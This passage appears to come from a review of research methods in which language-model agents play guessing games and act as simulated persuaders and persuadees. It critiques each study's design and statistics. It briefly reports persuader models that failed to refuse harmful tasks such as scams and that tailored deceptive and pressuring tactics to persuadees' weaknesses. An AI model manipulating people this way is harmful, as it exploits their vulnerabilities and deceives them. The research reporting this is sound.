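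Temperature had less influence. Raising it widened the spread of Qwen2-72B's answers somewhat but barely changed their average. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of the later Qwen 2.5 model and found that each concentrated on one or two numbers, while people's choices spread across several steps of reasoning. The largest gave 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation.

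Teo also found that quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, could matter more than any persona. The version with 3 billion parameters averaged about 0.9 when stored at four bits per parameter and about 44.5 at eight bits. Quantisation had no consistent effect across the other sizes, but this case is a good reason to record the quantisation setting and keep it the same throughout a study.

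### Reasoning or recall

The game is famous, so the models' training data probably included discussions of it. To test whether this affected the models' answers, Pan and colleagues changed the ratio from 2/3 to 1/2 and to 51/100. The two new ratios are so close that a player who reasons from the rules should give almost the same answer for both.

| Version of the game | Winning number | Average answer |
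|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1/2 | 6.21 | 12.4 |
| Ratio of 51/100 | 11.85 | 23.2 |
| Ratio of 51/100, prompt names the famous game | 6.46 | 12.7 |

The averages come from dividing each winning number by its ratio. With a ratio of 51/100, the average was nearly twice as high, but it fell back once the prompt mentioned that the game was a variation of the famous one. This addition did not change the rules, so the drop is good evidence that some agents were relying on training data about the game.

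Bad arithmetic may explain part of the original gap. One agent calculated that 51/100 of 51 is still 51, and so chose 51. But naming the famous game does not make the multiplication easier, so arithmetic cannot easily explain why the average fell again.

Another variant made the usual answer wrong. The winning number was now 5 plus half the average. In equilibrium everyone names the same number $x$, and that number has to equal the target:

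$$x = 5 + \frac{x}{2}, \qquad x = 10$$

Starting from 50, a player who reasons step by step gets 30, 20, 15 and 12.5, approaching 10. Some agents using Qwen2-72B and Mistral's 8x22B chose 10 in the first round, and these models' guesses moved towards 10 in later rounds, so they could do more than repeat 0, the memorised answer to the standard game.

Not every agent managed this. One worked out 30, 20 and 15 correctly, but then wrote that games of this kind usually end at the lowest possible number, and answered 0. If every agent answered 0, the winning number would be 5. Pan and colleagues list this as a decision that contradicts the agent's reasoning. The obvious source is the classic game, where 0 would have been right.

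The agent told to play a seven-year-old, described in the section on personas, answered 40, which is close to the human average of 36.73. But it got there by working down from 100, and Nagel found that starting from 100 did not fit most people's choices. Even adults don't usually reason this way, so anyone who saw only the answer would have wrongly thought the agent was behaving quite like a person.

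### Comparison with human players

Pan and colleagues conclude that their results agree with earlier studies, including Nagel's, and that this confirms such simulations are reliable. The table compares the average answers, with the human figures averaged over Nagel's four groups.

| Players | Round 1 | Round 3 | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 15.9 | 9.2 (round 4) |
| Qwen2-72B, basic prompt | 50.6 | 35.3 | 25.2 (round 5) |
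| Qwen2-72B, step-by-step prompt | 19.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 (round 5) |

Both people and agents moved towards 0 in every row. But this is weak evidence that the agents reason like people, because much simpler players would do the same. If everyone just repeated the previous winning number, the average would fall by a third each round, from a starting value of 36.7 to 24.5, 16.3 and 10.9. Those averages are close to the human results, although these players never think about each other.

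In every later round, Nagel's players most often chose numbers about two steps below the previous average. They kept reasoning to roughly the same depth from a lower starting point, so the fall towards 0 doesn't mean that people reason more deeply as they gain experience. Pan and colleagues therefore read too much into the trend when they take the agents' falling numbers as a sign that the agents understand the game and consider the other players.

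How closely Qwen2-72B matched humans in how fast the average fell depended on the prompt. The human average fell by about 37 per cent per round. Qwen2-72B's fell by about 43 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, but by only 16 per cent with the basic prompt.

Neither prompt matches the level of people's guesses. People started at 36.7, well below the agents with the basic prompt and well above those told to think step by step. A researcher could probably find a wording in between that gives 36.7, but only if they already knew the human result. In a persuasion study without human data, they could not tell which prompt to trust.

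Mistral's 8x7B averaged 36.63 with the basic prompt, a tenth of a point from Nagel's figure for human players. But Pan and colleagues tried six models with at least two prompts each, so one close match could easily be luck. There was also no reason to expect in advance that this model would be the closest to humans.

Other studies also find that models' guesses differ in level from people's, but not always in the same direction. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, agents reasoned less deeply than people, although their answers converged in a similar way over repeated rounds. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found that newer models reasoned more deeply than people. According to Teo's summary, the models guessed around 18 and people around 37.

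The comparison with Nagel is also imperfect because the players had different information. Nagel's players sat in a room with their opponents, competed for money and saw every number after each round. The agents in the basic game learned only the winning number, and the prompt did not specify whether their opponents were people or programs.

That omission can greatly affect the agents' answers. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) told 28 models that their opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves, and ran each version 50 times per model. For the 21 models that clearly distinguished between opponents, the median answer was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Kim treats this distinction as a sign of self-awareness, but it could also come from training text about people and computers. Some of the low numbers in AgentScope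 may therefore come from agents that assumed their opponents were programs.

That assumption would not always have been accurate. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 when asked to play a three-player version.

Even the answer of 20 against humans is closer to the winning number than to a typical human guess. In Nagel's first round, people guessed 36.7 on average, and 24.5 would have won on average. The models were predicting what people would do and trying to beat them, whereas a simulated persuadee must respond to an argument as a person would, including when that response is a mistake.

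## Setting up a persuasion experiment with simulated persuadees

Without a theory or human data to check its results against, a persuasion experiment depends on comparisons the researcher plans in advance. The main ones are between a persuadee's opinion before and after a conversation, and between persuadees who read arguments and those who read something else.

### From a claim to a conversation

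The researcher first chooses a claim on which the agent's opinion can move. If the backbone model already agrees with the claim, the persuader has almost nothing to change. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses 55 policy statements written for the purpose, because many existing survey questions concern facts or points of consensus. One is that congestion pricing should fund public transport in major cities, which is similar to the charge the shop owner opposes. The researchers first measured each model's prior opinion on every statement. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average priors ranged from about 2 for cultural norms to about 6 for social questions such as abortion and assisted dying.

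In a good design, the persuader supports the charge in half the runs and opposes it in the other half. If agents move towards the persuader's position in both cases, they are responding to the conversation. If they move towards supporting the charge whichever side the persuader argues, the model's prior is the more likely cause.

The persuadee's starting belief can come from its persona or from the backbone model's own answer. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own answer, and checked the starting answers by asking five models the same questions five more times. GPT-4o's repeated answers barely varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.05 on a five-point scale. Yet the most common repeated answer matched the score recorded at the start of the conversation only 66 per cent of the time. Random sampling can't explain this gap when the answers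 are so stable, so the cause was probably some difference in how the program asked the question. The question should therefore have exactly the same wording before and after the conversation. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the recorded starting score was 1.13 points away from the average of the repeats, so its score could change by a full point without any argument.

The researcher then writes a prompt for each role. The persuader's prompt contains the goal, and the persuadee's contains a persona but neither the persuader's goal nor any hint about whether to give in. The researcher must also decide whether the persuader may change its own mind. In some of Bozdag and colleagues' conversations about false claims, the persuader seems to have drifted towards the persuadee's position. The persuadee then reported agreeing with its partner, but its score dropped when the final question reminded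 it of the original claim. A probe that states the claim in full avoids this confusion.

The number of turns should be fixed in advance. In Bozdag and colleagues' longer conversations, most persuaders had their greatest influence in their first two attempts, so a few exchanges may be enough. Stopping as soon as the persuadee agrees is risky, because it gives the persuader repeated chances to catch a random "yes". Suppose an agent's opinion never changes, but it accepts any given request 5 per cent of the time because of sampling. After ten requests, the chance that it has accepted at least once is

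$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A persuader that does nothing except repeat its request would seem to succeed in two conversations out of five.

### Control dialogues

A control dialogue, such as idle chat, shows how much the persuadee's answers change without any arguments. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents changed sides on a controversial claim and still held the new position after eight unrelated questions. With GPT-4.1 nano, this happened in 63 to 69 per cent of trials, depending on the type of argument, and in 52 per cent of baseline trials, which used no persuasion tactic. The tactics therefore added at most 18 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline rate was 87 per cent, higher than the rate for any type of argument. Without the baseline, Llama would have seemed the easiest model to persuade.

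The same study shows why the type of control matters. Agents had a conversation about a controversial topic, a neutral conversation with the same number of turns, or no conversation. They then did an unrelated task, either writing code or researching a question on the web.

| Average time on the later task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |
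| Web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |

Persuasion halved the coding time and made web research 56 per cent longer compared with the neutral conversation, but changed both times much less compared with no conversation. So much of the contrast comes from the neutral conversation, perhaps because its content also affected the agents. Times also varied widely between runs.

Three controls would test most alternative explanations for a change in the shop owner's answer. The first repeats the belief probe with no conversation in between to measure how much the answer varies by itself. The second replaces the persuasion with idle chat of the same length to check for persona drift. In the third, the persuader says repeatedly that it supports the charge but gives no reasons. If this works as well as a full argument, the agent playing the shop owner is giving in to pressure.

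### What counts as being persuaded

The usual measure is the persuasion delta, which is the change in stated belief from before to after, counted as positive when it goes the persuader's way. The effect of the arguments is the difference between two of these:

$$\text{effect} = \Delta_{\text{arguments}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}$$

Bozdag and colleagues divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction. On their five-point scale, a persuadee that goes from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, because it could have risen by 3. One that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1. This makes claims with different starting points easier to compare, but one step near the top of the scale counts for more than two steps in the middle, so it is best to report the raw change as well.

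Stated belief is only one possible outcome, and each of the common ones has its own blind spot.

| Outcome | How the researcher records it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | The persuadee answers a fixed question | Whether the agent is only agreeing with the text in its prompt |
| Agreement in the text | A person or a language model reads the transcript | Shifts that the persuadee never expresses, and politeness that looks like agreement |
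| A choice | The persuadee votes, accepts a request or picks an answer | How close it was to choosing differently, and why it chose as it did |
| A payment | The persuadee gives away pretend money | What it would do if the money were worth something to it |

Bozdag and colleagues compared several of these measures. Human annotators read 125 conversations and judged whether the persuadee agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgements matched the persuadee's own report 76 per cent of the time. When the persuadee had to pick from a list of worded positions, its choice fell on the same side as its reported score in more than 90 per cent of cases in most settings. These results are good evidence that agents report their positions consistently within a conversation, but weaker evidence of lasting opinion change, because the persuadee chose from the list after the same conversation and the same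 arguments could influence both answers.

A harder test of persuasion is whether it affects a later choice in a different setting. Jeong and colleagues found that a persuasive conversation changed agents' web research by a similar amount whether or not it had changed their stated opinion. The agents that were easiest to persuade also didn't reliably show larger changes in behaviour. However, the tasks were unrelated to the claims, so the result doesn't show that an agent persuaded about car charges would ignore its new opinion when voting on those charges.

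Models may also refuse to take part in tasks involving payments or manipulation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model plays a con artist seeking a donation, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every time. The study counts a refusal as zero, so the model's low score is a poor measure of its ability. In another, models had to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. Among the paragraphs that supported the false claim, its success rate was 91 per cent, compared with a median of 63 per cent. Reports should therefore give the refusal rate and the success rate separately.

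### Reading a belief from token probabilities

If the persuadee answers a probe with a single letter or number, small changes of opinion can disappear. The belief-cascade researchers avoided this by using the backbone model's probabilities for all the answers instead of a single drawn one. Their probe offers seven options, from A (strongly disagree) through D (neutral) to G (strongly agree). The program reads the probability of each letter, rescales the seven so that they add up to 1, and computes

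$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th option. The result is 0 for certain strong disagreement, 0.5 for certain neutrality and 1 for certain strong agreement.

Suppose the shop owner's agent gives these probabilities before and after a conversation about the charge:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
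| After | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

Before the conversation, the sum of $p_k(k-1)$ is 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.85, so $b$ = 1.85/6 ≈ 0.31. Afterwards the sum is 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 2.25, so $b$ = 0.375 and the persuasion delta is about +0.07. At temperature 0, the agent would have answered C both times, and the researcher would have recorded no change.

An agent that splits its probability equally between A and G gets the same single number, 0.5, as an agent that is certain to answer D, so the researcher should save all seven probabilities. Some model services don't provide them, in which case the researcher can ask many copies of the agent the same question and use the share of copies that give each answer.

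### Persuasion in a network

The belief-cascade study used this probe to follow opinions as they spread. It replaced the accounts in five real Twitter networks, each with 18 to 42 members, with language-model agents and kept only the pattern of who follows whom. In one setting, the most-followed agent was a persuader that argued for the statement. The other setting added a second persuader, relatively far from the first, that argued against it. The remaining agents were persuadees, and every agent in a run used the same backbone model.

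The study comprised 4,400 runs, covering every combination of two settings, five networks, four models and 55 statements twice. Each run lasted ten rounds. In each round, the persuaders posted first. The persuadees then read their feeds and could post, comment, repost, like or follow, without seeing what other persuadees did in the same round. At the end of the round, every persuadee answered the probe.

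The persuadees' starting beliefs came from their positions in the network. To see how this works, imagine a reader who starts at the persuader and hops from agent to agent along the links, but returns to the persuader with a probability of 15 per cent at each step. An agent's score $s$ is the share of time the reader spends there, a measure known as Personalized PageRank. With one persuader, the program stretched the scores so that the lowest became 0.1 and the highest 0.9. With two, each persuadee had a score $s_1$ for its closeness to the supporter and $s_2$ for its closeness to the opponent, and its starting belief was

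$$b_0 = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}$$

A persuadee with scores of 0.03 and 0.01 would start at 0.75. The program then turned each number into a sentence in the persona, such as "You somewhat agree with the statement".

#### One persuader or two

With one persuader, the average belief on most topics moved away from the model prior and towards the persuader's side. With GPT-4o, 53 per cent of persuadees had their belief scores rise by at least 0.1 and ended in favour. With two persuaders, average beliefs ended much closer to the model prior, so a debate between two agents about the city's charge might mostly reveal the backbone model's prior on such charges.

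The result for one persuader is less certain than it looks, because the two settings also used different rules for writing personas. A belief of 0.5 produced a persona with no strong opinion when there were two persuaders, but one that somewhat agrees when there was only one. The rule for one persuader also had no wording for disagreement. The paper describes the persona as following the persuadee's current belief. If the program rewrote the persona after each round, beliefs could rise without any argument from the persuader. A neutral persuadee's prompt would state that it somewhat agreed. If it then firmly answered "somewhat agree", which scores 0.83 on the probe, the program would change the prompt to "You strongly agree".

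Other results from the same study fit this explanation. With one persuader, persuadees that saw more of its posts did not move further towards it in the next round. But the posts did have some effect. When the researchers reversed the stance of the persuader's opening post in a small additional test, average belief among GPT-4.1 agents fell by 0.107 between the first and last rounds, whereas it had risen by 0.049 with the original post. Runs with the same personas and a silent persuader would show how much of the rise was due to persuasion.

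#### The effect of a dense network

One of the five networks had 65 per cent of all possible links, while the others had 10 to 26 per cent. A lone persuader did worse in the denser network. Depending on the model, 22 to 52 per cent of persuadees there moved towards the persuader by at least 0.1, compared with 69 to 83 per cent in the other networks. With two persuaders, more agents moved towards the supporter in the dense network (49 to 68 per cent) than in the others (37 to 55 per cent).

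The paper suggests that conversation among well-connected peers overwhelms a lone persuader's influence. A simpler explanation is that starting beliefs depended on closeness to the persuader. In a dense network nearly everyone is close, so almost all of these persuadees began in agreement and their agreement could increase only slightly. Shuffling the starting beliefs among the agents would separate the two explanations, and several dense networks would be needed to tell whether density itself matters.

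#### Relayed arguments and silent shifts

The program logged every post that each agent saw, so the researchers could relate exposure to the next change in belief. With two persuaders, each post from the supporter was associated with a rise in belief of 0.0025 to 0.0055, and each post from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. A persuadee saw about 50 posts from each side, and over the whole run the supporter's posts were associated with a total rise of 0.16 to 0.26 and the opponent's with a total fall of 0.22 to 0.32. These directions held for all four models and all 11 topics.

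Persuadees also passed arguments on. When an agent saw the opponent's position through a peer that had adopted it, its belief tended to fall slightly, by a total of 0.015 to 0.053 over a run. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize exposure. On a topic where the model prior is negative, more peers will relay the opponent's posts, and more readers will move towards the opponent anyway. Adjusting for topic and network removed most of the association, but it returned when the researchers also adjusted for the reader's previous belief. A stronger test would block relayed posts for a random half of the persuadees.

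Persuadees rarely expressed the shifts that the probe detected. Only 0.18 per cent of their messages reversed a position, and 12.4 per cent softened one. The shifts aren't necessarily evidence of hidden convictions, because the probe's prompt included up to ten posts from the feed, and the persuasive text in those posts may itself have changed the probabilities. A second probe without the posts would show how much of the shift remains.

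### Conversations between two agents

In a network of agents, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. A conversation between two agents avoids that problem. Bozdag and colleagues had one model, the persuader, try to convince another, the persuadee, of subjective claims or misinformation, using either a single message or a longer conversation. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective persuaders, and both were about 30 per cent more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. Persuadees changed their positions more in longer conversations. Resistance to persuasion depended on the type of claim. GPT-4o was over 50 per cent more resistant to misinformation than Llama 3.3 70B, but it was not the most resistant model in long conversations about subjective claims.

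The study's ranking of three Claude models as persuaders also matched the ranking from an earlier human experiment. This is only mild support, since a random ordering of three models would match one time in six.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, studied whether LLM persuaders behave ethically. They wrote 472 tasks with harmful goals, such as financial scams, and 100 with neutral ones. GPT-4o played the persuadee, which accepted or rejected each request. They limited conversations to 15 turns because later messages became repetitive. In part of the study, the persuadee had one of five personality profiles: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient.

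Most of the eight persuader models failed to refuse harmful tasks consistently. Persuaders also adapted their use of unethical tactics, such as deception and pressure, when they knew the persuadee's weaknesses, even when the goal was neutral. These findings concern what the persuader wrote, so they don't require a realistic persuadee, but findings about acceptance rates do. A persona described as gullible may give in because its prompt says it is gullible. Liu and colleagues also left out tasks with positive goals because the persuadee accepted them too easily.

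Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most harmful tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted, which is worrying. The researchers scored tactics only on the tasks each model accepted, so the results don't show that Claude was more manipulative than the other models. Comparing the models on tasks they all accepted would be fairer.

### A simulated election

Votes are a tempting measure of persuasion because they are easy to count. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulates a platform like X on which two candidates compete for 16 voters. Another agent invents news, including scandals about the leading candidate. Agents can act once an hour from nine to five and keep a diary as their memory. The voters run on eight different models. They can vote or abstain at the end of each day, and the program prompts them to choose a candidate at the end of the simulation. Each agent's background consists of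 scores for six political attitudes and the Big Five traits, and the two candidates always have nearly opposite backgrounds.

Bao ran 11 simulations. In the six that used the same set of voters, Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four elections it entered, GPT-4.1 mini won two of its four, and Claude 3.5 Haiku won none. Bao suggests that Gemini's superior abilities contributed to its wins. But in the six simulations where the agents' backgrounds varied (one simulation belongs to both groups), Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini each won two, and two were tied. Gemini's four wins in the first group may therefore depend on that particular set of voters.

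A separate language model labelled the messages with 25 persuasion techniques, and appeals to credibility, emotion and logic were the most common. The labels don't show which messages changed a vote, and Gemini received the most labels largely because it posted the most. The voters' backgrounds had little visible connection with their choices, so the voters may have been influenced by the feed, each other or the tendencies of their backbone models. In some runs, voters kept demanding promises in "ink", apparently meaning signed documents, and repeated the slogan "no ink, no vote". The agents were copying each other in a way that would be hard to foresee from a conversation between two of them.

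A better test of persuasion would rerun the same election without the candidates' messages and check whether the votes change.

### How far the results extend to other agents

These experiments give good evidence that one agent's messages can change another agent's answers. They give weaker evidence about which models are persuasive or easily persuaded in general, because the results depend heavily on which models are paired and on the task.

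*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) shows how much the effect of persuasion varies by target among newer models. In one experiment, the estimated effect of GPT-5.4's persuasion was 0.46 on GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.16 on Gemma 4 31B and 0.00 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, however, the effect on Sonnet was 0.23, so it was not immune.

The choice of task matters at least as much. Across the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, seven different models came first. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and among the five most advanced models the average was zero. Rankings were no more similar between tests that measured the same kind of outcome, such as a change in belief, than between tests that measured different kinds. The rankings also depended on the persona. When models tried to persuade a simulated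 person to eat less meat, the rankings for the two personas had a correlation of −0.30, so the models that did well with one tended to do worse with the other.

A careful researcher therefore names both models, the claim, the persona and the outcome when stating a conclusion. For example, the researcher might report that a persuader running on model A raised the stated support of the shop owner, simulated by model B, by 10 points more than idle chat did. To call model A persuasive in general, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with other persuadees and claims.

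### A simulated persuadee beside a human

Agents can also influence people by appearing to be persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with a persuader agent about healthy eating. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow persuadee. Yuu was sceptical at first. In two of these groups, its prompt switched at the third of five turns and it began to agree. In the other, it never agreed. Some participants chatted with Yuu beforehand to build rapport.

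Among people who first had a friendly introductory chat with Yuu, attitudes improved by 0.625 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu came to agree than when it stayed sceptical. The two groups differed only in Yuu's behaviour, so this is good evidence that its behaviour mattered. There is less evidence that adding Yuu helps persuasion. The group without Yuu improved by 0.358 points more than the group with a sceptical Yuu, and only about 0.27 points less than the group with an agreeable one. The 0.27-point difference was not statistically significant. Without the introductory chat, the agreeable Yuu did slightly worse than no Yuu, but that difference wasn't significant either.

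Participants' acceptance rose sharply at the turn when Yuu gave in. But in the first two turns, while Yuu was raising objections, their acceptance had been lower than in the group without Yuu. Part of the rise may therefore have been a recovery from doubts Yuu had encouraged.

The attitude measure compared how people ate before the conversation with how they said afterwards that they would like to eat. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so some of the improvement would have appeared without any persuasion. This affects all four groups, so the comparisons between them still hold, but the experiment can't show whether anyone's diet changed. It also doesn't show that simulated persuadees respond to arguments as people do, because Yuu changed its mind on a schedule, whatever the persuader said.

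## Whether simulated persuadees respond as people do

Unlike Yuu, whose change of mind is scripted, most simulated persuadees respond to what the persuader writes. Researchers can therefore test whether they respond as people do by giving both the same arguments, as several teams did in 2026. The agents' average opinions often ended up close to people's, but the agents were much less reliable for predicting which arguments work, which persuader is best and who will change their mind.

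### How people's beliefs move during a conversation

Most studies measure an opinion only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also measured it after every message from the persuader. Their web platform, PersuasionTrace, recorded 255 conversations, each with a different person in the United States. The persuader was GPT-5, whose prompt limited it to short messages and allowed it to lie. Each person first rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. Most conversations lasted four turns.

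Of three groups totalling 162 people, one discussed standard claims in writing, another discussed standard claims aloud, and the third discussed decisions from their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job. Each group moved further towards GPT-5's side than a control group that discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The control group had only nine people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

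The other 84 people discussed the claim about social media, and a clustering program sorted their belief paths into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending on average about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The 40 in the other shifted a long way early on, drifted partly back, and ended on average about 44 points closer. The average across all 84 is about 23 points, which fits neither group.

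The split into two groups may come from the method, since the researchers set the program to find two groups and it would have done so even if people ranged smoothly from stubborn to persuadable. People who agreed more with the claim at the start were also more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because someone who starts at 95 can drop further than someone who starts at 55. Still, a simulated population should reproduce this spread, including the many people who hardly move.

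### A persuadee made of linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee that calculates its opinion with a Bayesian network instead of using a language model's answer. A Bayesian network is a set of statements, each with a probability of being true, joined by arrows that represent how the truth of one affects the probability of another. The network for the social media claim includes the statements that constant use of feeds shortens attention spans and that shorter attention spans impair thinking.

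The team made networks for 27 claims. For each claim, Gemini 3 Flash generated four related beliefs and the arrows between them. A version of Llama 3.1 then estimated how likely an American adult would be to hold each combination of beliefs. The networks therefore contain language models' estimates of how people's beliefs fit together, not survey data.

Every message from the persuader goes through three steps. First, GPT-5.4 mini splits the message into at most five arguments. The model scores each argument on how strongly it supports the persuader's goal ($p$, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief ($r$, from 0 to 1), and how much it appeals to logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.

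Second, ordinary code updates the beliefs. For an argument that helps the persuader, it multiplies the odds of the relevant belief by

$$1 + \frac{\phi}{3}\,r\,u, \qquad u = 2(p - 0.5)$$

Here $\phi$ is the argument's force, which depends on whether this persuadee responds to logic, emotion or authority. When an argument hurts the persuader's case, $u$ is negative, and the code instead divides the odds by $1 + \frac{\phi}{3} r |u|$. A change in one belief then affects the others through the network.

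Suppose the shop owner believes with probability 0.30 that an exemption for collections would protect the shop's trade. The persuader makes a good argument for this claim, with $\phi = 0.9$, $r = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$. The multiplier is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.192, which raises the probability from 0.30 to about 0.34. If the owner would support the charge with probability 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, the probability of support rises from 0.32 to about 0.335. A single argument therefore has a small effect on support, and it works by changing the owner's belief about something the owner cares about.

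In the third step, GPT-5.4 mini writes the reply, using the updated beliefs, the conversation so far and the list of arguments. The researcher records the belief from the network, so a polite reply cannot raise it. But a language model still scores each argument's strength, and any bias in those scores will affect the result.

### The Bayesian persuadee against prompted models

Moore and colleagues compared this persuadee with two simpler ones. The first was a language model given a short prompt to reply as the participant and report its agreement. The second model's prompt also included the related beliefs, but no rule for updating them. The table gives the results of five tests, with a dash where there is no human figure.

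| Test | People | Bayesian persuadee | Prompted model | Prompted model with related beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 100 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | – | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | – | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Rank of repetition among six persuaders | – | 6th | 2nd | 1st |
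| Error in replays of real conversations | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

GPT-5.4 gave the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind and the beliefs reported at each turn, so the scores reflect a language model's notion of how people behave. The prompt for the Bayesian persuadee's replies also includes detailed advice on keeping them short, asking questions and pushing back, which the other two prompts lack. This advice may explain some of the gap of about 17 points. Giving a prompted model the same advice without the network would show how much.

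To measure the gap between how far arguments for and against a claim moved the persuadee, the researchers paired conversations with mirrored starting points. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the model with related beliefs in its prompt went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against. The Bayesian persuadee had the smallest gap on average, but that doesn't necessarily make it the most human. A persuadee that never changed its mind would have a gap of zero, and real people may well be easier to move in one direction.

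The repetition test replaced GPT-5 with a program that repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the claim was true or that it was false. Both prompted models moved more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved a prompted model's rating from 0.027 to 0.030, while repetition moved it to 0.92. The persuader was arguing against the claim in that case, so the model may have mistakenly rated its agreement with the repeated sentence instead of the claim.

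The Bayesian persuadee passes the repetition test almost by design. Its scoring instructions don't count unexplained assertions as appeals to logic, so a repeated sentence has little force and hardly changes the odds.

The researchers also ranked the repeating program alongside GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The program came second when one prompted model played the persuadee, first with the other, and last with the Bayesian persuadee. Nobody tested the six persuaders on people, so the true order is unknown. But it is hard to believe that a program repeating one sentence would persuade people better than four or five of the strongest language models. The result is good evidence that a plainly prompted model ranks persuaders poorly, but much weaker evidence that the Bayesian persuadee ranks the other five correctly.

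Only the replay test compared simulated outcomes with those of particular people. It used the 84 conversations about social media, and each simulated persuadee started with the same beliefs as a real person. The errors barely differed, and all three simulated persuadees predicted people's final beliefs slightly better than another person with similar starting beliefs did. Average answers score well on this test, so smaller errors do not show that a simulated persuadee responds more like a human than a real person does. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, a persuadee that always gives the average answer has errors about 29 per cent smaller than those of another person chosen at random. The test also covers only one claim, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

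### Agents paired with real readers

Other studies have more human data for each comparison. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants gave their view on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and answered again. Six models then played each participant, with that person's starting opinion, demographic details and personality scores in the prompt.

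For five of the six models, the average final opinion did not differ significantly from the human average. GPT-5 Mini's average was the closest, 0.01 points away. But its answers for individual people were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error of the six, because it was too high for some people and too low for others, and these errors cancelled out in the overall average.

The models also changed their answers more often than people did, but in smaller steps. Most of them gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. When they had to guess people's starting opinions from demographics and personality, all six failed, and their final opinions were then also wrong on average. This is a serious problem for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from the opinions the previous one produced. Later rounds can therefore start from unrealistic opinions even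 if the first round used real ones.

Participants and models also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were. The correlation between a person's ranking and that of the agent playing them was about zero for every model (−0.04 to 0.02). People disagreed so much that no model could have predicted their rankings well by applying one standard to everyone. But the models tended to prefer the same comments whichever person they were playing, so a researcher who tested messages on these agents would see a clear favourite that people don't share.

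*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. Each of its 3,016 pairs of replies has one that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The posts come from a collection published in 2016, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but that should have made the task easier.

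Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 had similar error rates but opposite biases. Gemini accepted about 80 per cent of the replies and GLM about 33 per cent, when the correct share was 50 per cent. A researcher would conclude that people are easy to persuade if they used Gemini, and hard to persuade if they used GLM. However, predicting how a stranger will react to a single reply is hard. Having human readers make the same predictions would show how much of the error comes from the difficulty of the task.

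The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. Replies that brought in new material worked better on people but worse on the models. The models gave less weight than people to emotion and more to signs of credibility. PersuasionTrace reports a related result on credibility. Among the 32 people who discussed standard claims in writing, those who saw more appeals to authority changed their views less. The same was true in 750 earlier debates that the team reanalysed. Both results were only just statistically significant.

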